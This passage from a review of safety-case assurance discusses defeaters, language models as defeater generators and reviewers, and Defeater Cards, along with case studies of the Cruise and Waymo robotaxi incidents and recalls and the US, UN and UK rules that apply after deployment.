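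They also question what counts as a defeater. Some published examples, such as a power failure, are ways for a system to fail, and ordinary safety analysis should find them anyway. The drone battery that comes loose in flight also belongs in a failure analysis. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) is an early example of the trend. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, the model could suggest defeaters such as software bugs and environmental risks.

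This objection is stronger for component faults than for the changes that operational defeaters are meant to catch. For example, when a workshop installs a different camera, nothing has failed, so a failure analysis of the car could easily miss the change.

The two sides also disagree about the harm a bad suggestion can do. Viger argues that a hallucinated defeater creates false doubt, not false confidence, so the worst result is too much caution. Graydon and Lehman respond to such proposals by arguing that supervising a model is a different task from thinking for oneself, and that nobody knows how well people do the supervising. They worry that engineers will be tempted to take shortcuts. A team that reads only the model's list loses the defeaters that only people would have found, which were 23% of the total in Viger's study, as interpreted above. Searching first and consulting the model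 afterwards, as the practitioners do, seems the best protection against this loss.

Graydon and Lehman also suggest that if a language model has only learned common patterns of defeaters, engineers might do as well with a checklist of those patterns, which would cost less. The taxonomy would be an obvious checklist to try.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the broader task of reviewing a whole assurance case. Each model reviewed four cases against four criteria, one of which was how well the argument stands up to criticism. Using three prompt styles, with five runs of each, produced 960 reviews.

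One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5. When the prompt contained only the case and the criterion, the average ratings for informativeness were between 2.65 and 3.65. When the prompt also included step-by-step instructions and a worked example, the averages improved to between 1.1 and 2.05. The prompt mattered more than the choice of model, though DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best overall.

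In one review, DeepSeek-R1 found that an infusion pump's safety case gave no support for its claim to have dealt with overinfusion. It suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. This feedback is useful, but a simple program that looks for claims with no support attached would also have found the gap.

The models also scored the quality of the cases, but agreed no better than the human reviewers of GPT-4's defeaters did. The models' multi-rater kappa was between −0.16 and 0.15. Yu and colleagues had no reference set of correct reviews, so they could not calculate how many real flaws the models caught. They conclude that people still need to refine the reviews, because the models sometimes hallucinate or give advice too generic to help.

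### What the older results can't show

All of these models are now well behind the best available. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newest of the four model reviewers came out in the first half of 2025. Rohlinger and colleagues published in 2026, but the defeaters they analysed came from GPT-4. The figures of 5% hopeless hallucinations and 25% confirmed defeaters therefore apply to an old model, and a current one would very likely do better on both. It could also read a complete safety case with the design documents, whereas GPT-4 worked from fragments. Yu and colleagues' conclusion about human reviewers also doesn't establish what is necessary today.

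However good a model is, it can't learn from the design documents that a depot is short of staff. Newer models are also harder to test because they are more likely to have seen the published examples during training. Viger and colleagues put all 171 defeaters online, along with their assessments, so a fair test of a current model needs an unpublished safety case.

Viger has also begun trying language models for impact assessment. In preliminary tests, they were good at finding the affected elements when the update was very constrained, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. It is much harder to work out which claims depend on how a camera handles reflections at a waterfront. Viger was still evaluating a wider range of updates in 2025.

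### A defeater card, filled in

A defeater is of little use if the people who run the system can't understand it two years later. Defeater Cards, the standard form mentioned earlier, help with this. Gohar and colleagues group the card's 16 criteria into five themes: where the defeater came from, whether outsiders can audit it, how well the team justified it, how good the response is, and whether there is a record of the debate. One criterion covers monitoring arrangements and the events that should lead to a new evaluation.

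Their main example concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. It combines data from radar, cameras and other aircraft's position broadcasts to avoid collisions. In shortened form, the card reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | The drone reliably identifies and classifies all nearby hazards in the air |
| Defeater | When the sensors disagree, the system's confidence drops and it alternates between "avoid" and "ignore" |
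| Source | Simulated trials, then real test flights in Arizona in 2024 |
| Underlying assumption | Sensor noise is the same in every environment |
| Severity | Moderate to high: evasive manoeuvres came late in 2 of 8 test flights |
| Trigger | Mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon or partial cloud |
| Frequency | 15% of 100 test missions |
| Monitoring and mitigation | Limit the camera's movement so that it does not point too close to the sun |
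| Limitations | Not available on all airframes |
| Residual risk | The drone may still miss another aircraft, so it needs cautious alerts and emergency procedures |
| Status | Open |

The card is far more informative than a one-line defeater. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but according to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make the combined result worse. The card also shows that drones without the camera limit are still exposed.

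The card is incomplete as a monitoring plan, though. Its trigger is a kind of weather rather than a threshold at which someone should reopen the safety case, and its monitoring entry lists a design change but no monitor. Test flights had also already shown the defeater to be true when the team wrote the card, whereas Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's operational defeaters are hypothetical at first.

An operator could fill the gap by counting the missions in which confidence drops. At the rate seen in testing, about 30 of 200 missions would have such a drop. A trigger set at 39 would go off only about 5% of the time if that rate had not changed. The trigger should be lower for drones with the camera limit, which ought to have fewer such missions.

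The second case study is a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out logical operations for uses such as drug delivery. It shows that the form can be used for very different systems. Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards, from seven systems.

Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature were so general that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The card's questions prompt people to explain how the failure would happen and what it would affect. A team can still game the process by leaving out serious defeaters or recording only minor ones, which Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking. They recommend trying the cards first where one team develops a system and another maintains it. They describe their case studies as showing that the idea is feasible, not as a test with users.

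### How far engineers have tested the operational method

None of this research tests Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method directly. The taxonomy and the cards could both help engineers apply it, but Gohar and colleagues don't cite it, even though their cards include monitors and triggers. Ratiu and colleagues raised eleven challenges to their own argument about safety performance indicators, which amounts to a small independent trial of the method. It shows that other people can follow the procedure, but not that the resulting monitors detect real problems in service.

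York's main guidance on autonomous systems doesn't fill the gap, because it stops at deployment. Hawkins and colleagues revised it in July 2026, four years after the first issue, but they mostly changed the stage on verification. The top claim in its model argument is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life", yet a developer could complete all 31 activities and still need another method to keep that claim true. One stage covers whether a system recognises the edge of its operating context. That could help a car that drives into snow, but it won't alert the manufacturer when a workshop fits a different camera.

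Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, consider what it would take to assure AI-based autonomous systems to the same standard as conventional ones. To narrow the remaining gaps, they recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would let engineers assess more rigorously whether their safety requirements are complete. They expect some uncertainty to remain however good the models are, because the systems and their surroundings are so complex, so they want engineers to keep revisiting the safety case and to be open about how strong each claim is.

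A causal model could also make the search for defeaters more systematic. For example, a model of missed pedestrians might link the coating on a windscreen to glare, and glare to missed detections. Each link could change in service, so engineers checking the links could find a defeater about replacement windscreens, but only if the model included the windscreen.

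## Robotaxi incidents and in-service regulation, 2023 to 2026

Investigations of two robotaxi companies produced unusually detailed public records of how a safety claim can fail on the road. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. In 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Nothing in these records indicates that either company used Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method. The claims, defeaters and triggers below are reconstructions, and defeaters are much easier to write once the failure is known.

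### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

Cruise commissioned two reports on the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's response, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined the reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

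| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane; the car continues to accelerate |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
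| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Cruise later told regulators that the car "braked aggressively", but according to Koopman it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her and braked hard only afterwards. The dragging ended because her body made a wheel slip, which put the software into a degraded mode. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

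According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was supposed to respond to a collision with a manoeuvre that minimised safety risks and other disruption. It would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on the type of collision. In a safety argument, the claim might read "the car's response to a collision does not add to the harm". This would need a supporting claim that the software correctly identifies what the car has hit and where that person or object is now, and the crash contradicted both claims.

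### Whether anyone could have written the defeater

Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. They had a point about the exact sequence of events, since few engineers would think of one car throwing a pedestrian into the path of another.

But engineers could have identified the defeater without predicting the sequence. They only had to ask what would make it dangerous for a car to move after a collision, and a person underneath it is an obvious answer. The sensor positions were a further clue, because engineers could have established before deployment that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the impact area. Koopman concludes that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

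This would have been more an ordinary defeater than an operational one. The recall covers software from October 2021 onwards, so the weakness had probably existed for two years before the crash, and no change in service created it. Graydon and Lehman's objection applies, because a good hazard analysis should have found the problem anyway. Leaving the defeater open and waiting for counter-evidence would also have been wrong, since the first piece was likely to be an injury. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The 100 taxis in the earlier examples would take 3 to 27 years to drive that far.

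Changing the design would have been far better than adding a monitor. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Cruise could have avoided the dragging entirely by having its cars wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

Monitoring could still have revealed related weaknesses. While the woman was in the Cruise car's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If Cruise's cars often accelerated like this, monitoring could have recorded it on trips where nobody was hurt.

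The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed Cruise's records after the crash. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of them with injuries. Engineers could also have replayed these conflicts and counted how often the software lost track of somebody close to the car.

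### The monitor that worked

Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. They could see and hear what was happening, so they already had what Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call counter-evidence.

Cruise's staff took hours to understand the crash. Twenty minutes afterwards, the company's incident team classed it as a minor collision, apparently because the remote centre had described it that way. Other contractors reached the scene and noticed that the car had moved after the impact. The team raised the classification to "major" after two hours. The crisis team received the first unambiguous message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning.

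A trigger that relies on staff to judge severity can fail when they misjudge it. Cruise could have used a trigger based on the car's data, such as "the car moved after a collision, and a pedestrian had been nearby in the previous ten seconds". That trigger would have gone off even though the software recorded the wrong type of impact.

At the start of the impact assessment, Cruise kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow the rebuttal that a case is isolated, but Cruise did not yet have the evidence for it. Its engineers were still searching old driving data and running simulations to find out whether the problem could recur, and they did not finish until 23 October.

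The next day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can suspend permits immediately if there is an unreasonable risk to the public. CBS News reported that the grounds included the vehicles' performance and misrepresentation of safety information. In its order, the DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre at a meeting on 3 October. Cruise attributed this partly to a poor internet connection while it played the video. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although more than 100 people at the company knew about it by the time of the meetings.

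Cruise stopped all its driverless cars on 26 October, 24 days after the crash. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. From the first night, Cruise could have imposed a narrower restriction by keeping every car stationary after a collision until a person had checked the scene. This would have blocked some streets. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move again so soon after a collision.

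Cruise never recovered. It cut its workforce by 24%, and by January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation, the company had ceased operations.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or a stop arm (a sign that swings out from its side). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of the company's cars stopped and then drove on too early.

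Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software could determine that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way and should move. The older feature caused this fault only in combination with the new predictions.

| Date | Event |
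|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | Waymo's field monitoring records what turns out to be the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a software fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school travel times |
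| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Several groups separately noticed that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses. Waymo found the problem in its own data, and its engineers traced the cause in October while analysing a rise in these events. NHTSA opened its investigation because of media reports, according to its *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025). In one case in Atlanta, a car drove around a bus while children were getting off. In Austin, all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras that record illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

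The published counts measure different things. Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations by late November, 20 by early December and 24 by mid-January, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations, counting only those for the behaviour it describes up to 14 November. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found only eight Austin citations in NHTSA's latest summary, where the total number of incidents is confidential.

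None of these figures is a rate, because nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for this number for each car. Drivers in Austin pass school buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, but they encounter far more buses than Waymo's cars do.

### Which trigger would have caught it

The relevant claim is that a car stays stopped until the bus switches off its signals. The most useful defeater would have been "someone has changed software that this behaviour depends on". An approved release like this one would not set off Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's version trigger. The trigger should instead go off before any release that changes the predictions, and engineers should then repeat the school bus tests. The tests would have to include situations in which the car might seem to be in the way, because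 a test with one bus on an empty road could miss the fault.

If the tests missed the software fault, the next chance to catch it was a monitor for cars that pass a school bus with its stop arm out. One confirmed case should be enough to reach the monitor's trigger, because every car was running the same software.

The monitor also needs data from outside the car. If the software fails to recognise a bus's signals, its log may show an ordinary parked bus and no violation. The cameras on the buses don't depend on that software. An agreement with the school district to send Waymo each recording straight away would have been a cheap way to monitor for violations.

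Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case within about a week of the wide deployment. But the installation wasn't finished until 56 days after that case, and the cars kept driving near school buses throughout.

The wording of the claim determines how many violations would defeat it. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. If a safety case claims only that the cars do this less often than people, the claim may still hold after a few violations, but a single violation defeats a claim that the cars always stay stopped. As with thresholds, developers should choose between these claims before they have the data.

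### When a fix counts as a rebuttal

On 5 November Waymo told the Austin district that updates to resolve the problem were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five more violations had happened since. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because installation continued until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3:00 to 7:00 pm. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would comply. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

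In a dialectic argument, this is a rebuttal. The counter-goal is that cars with the new software remain stopped, which Waymo supported with its validation of the update. To gather more evidence, the district provided seven buses and a car park in early December, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. A district official said there were "another two or three violations" after the test.

A test this short could not have established much. Suppose the cars approached a bus 100 times and stopped correctly every time. Cars that fail once in every 1,000 encounters would also pass such a test about 90% of the time. In general, if cars make no mistakes in *n* independent encounters, engineers can be 95% confident only that:

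failure rate < 3 / n (approximately)

To show that cars fail less than once in 10,000 encounters, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. They could collect that many only in simulation or on the road, and if they used simulation, they would also have to argue that it is realistic.

The 12 January case shows a different weakness in the rebuttal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues recommendations, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus in Austin, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

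Waymo's update could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this. It removed one reason for passing a bus, but the claim is that cars don't pass buses for any reason, and the claim also depends on people giving correct answers. Engineers should therefore link the fix to the cause it removes, and keep the challenge to the higher-level claim open until there is enough evidence from the road. They should also write an operational defeater for the fix itself, which could be "a car with the new software passes a stopped bus", again triggered by a single case. Ratiu and colleagues' check for repeated violations after a response would serve the same purpose.

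By that standard, the rebuttal had failed by January. NHTSA took up a similar question much later. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA has now opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

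The update may still have lowered the rate of incidents, even though most of them happened after it. The original fault was on the road for only about two months before Waymo had updated every car, and investigators had much longer to collect incidents afterwards.

Waymo also says that it has received no citations since March 2026. At the pace of the 12 citations in its recall report, it would have received roughly 30 during the school terms since then, so receiving none would be strong evidence of improvement. But this comparison assumes that the cars still encounter as many buses and that police and schools still report violations in the same way. Citation counts also exclude violations that weren't cited. If Waymo achieved the result partly by routing cars away from buses, its safety case should list that as a restriction, because the problem could return when the routes change.

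### Floods and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove on when it should have stopped. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

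This closely resembles the interim safety case that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend. One event met the trigger, and the operator narrowed the operating context before it had a complete solution. The new limits also need a defeater, because a road may flood where neither the forecast nor the map shows a risk.

The other problem is the most informative of all these cases, because a first response failed in a way that an engineer could have anticipated. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence:

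1. On 11 April a car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more cars did so on 19 April.
2. A safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them.
3. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between cones.
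4. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.
5. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The first response dealt with ramps and planned closures, but the incidents had disproved the more general claim that cars don't drive at speed into construction zones. In May the cars entered the zones in a different way, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If engineers had attached the challenge to the general claim in April, they would have had to ask, before lifting the restriction, how else a car could enter such a zone. Setting the trigger at one event might also have prevented the five cases on 19 April, because the first case had happened eight days earlier.

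Waymo never imposed a similar restriction for school buses, perhaps partly because of the cost. A robotaxi can still work on ordinary streets when it can't use freeways, but the Austin school district wanted the cars off the road for more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours.

### What regulators require after deployment

Cruise and Waymo made most of these decisions themselves. The United States, the United Nations and the United Kingdom have each developed rules for what happens after deployment, and they divide the work in different ways:

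| | United States | UN Regulation No. 185 | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Law since May 2024, with full implementation planned for 2027 |
| Link between monitoring and the safety case | None in crash reporting or recalls | Manufacturers need both | Monitoring against general safety principles |
| Who assesses the impact | The company, then NHTSA | The manufacturer, subject to audit and to the approval authority | The responsible company and the government |
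| Who can restrict operation | The company, state agencies with permit powers, and NHTSA through recalls | National authorities | The Secretary of State |

**United States.** NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The agency received reports on the Cruise crash under this order. The order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything, which helps explain why media reports prompted the Waymo investigation.

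Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can ask for almost anything, and companies that fail to answer face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. In December 2025, almost seven weeks after opening its investigation of Waymo, NHTSA asked how the company had learned of each incident, whether it had grounded or restricted any cars, and how it monitors whether the cars obey school bus signals. A company with an operational dialectic argument would already have most of the answers.

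A software recall may only record a change that the company has already made, rather than restrict the use of its vehicles. Waymo's cars stayed in service during the school bus recall, and Waymo had finished installing the fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall report. The report describes the defect, the events and the remedy, but it doesn't identify which claim in a safety case had failed or what evidence would show that the remedy was inadequate.

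The fastest outside intervention came from California's DMV, which suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect 22 days after the crash. The Austin school district had some of the best evidence about Waymo's cars, but it could only demand that they stop.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, lists it as Regulation No. 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations have six months after formal notification to object, so the regulation can't enter into force before late December 2026.

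The regulation is closer to the defeater-based process than US practice is. Manufacturers must present a safety case, run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, and monitor and report on performance after deployment. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must check the management system. Manufacturers therefore have both the argument and the data, but a general duty to monitor performance doesn't make engineers examine each claim and ask what could defeat it. UL 4600 comes closer by tying every indicator to a claim, though it is voluntary.

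According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the UN's own working group has already noted that the first version does not address remote assistance and that its provisions on safety cases and in-service monitoring need amendment or improvement. The omission of remote assistance is serious, given what happened in Austin on 12 January.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel Global Technical Regulation with similar requirements, meant for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's system of vehicle approvals. The regulation has no effect in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

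Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to meet this test. The Secretary of State must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and report on it every year. The government can demand information, order a company to correct a problem, impose fines, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Specialist inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame.

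Because the test covers traffic offences as well as safety, repeated violations could lead to action even if nobody crashed. The Act also lets one authority restrict a vehicle anywhere in Great Britain, while in the United States that power depends partly on the state. But the annual report covers performance in general, and an average can hide a group of taxis that fail in one district. Much also depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the in-use powers do not yet apply.

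### What the rules and the method could take from each other

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's process does not include a regulator, so the company that earns money from the fleet may also judge the rebuttals. Cruise's record shows how much can go wrong with that arrangement, even when staff have the evidence within seconds. The method also gives no formal role to outsiders, such as a school district with cameras on its buses, although their reports could easily serve as monitors.

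Regulators could treat a fix as a rebuttal that new evidence can defeat. A recall report could name the claim that failed, the evidence that the remedy works, and the event that would reopen the case. For Waymo's December 2025 recall, that event could have been a single illegal pass by a car with the new software. The NTSB has documented one that occurred on 12 January 2026, 33 days after Waymo filed the recall. NHTSA opened its query into the remedy almost ten months later.
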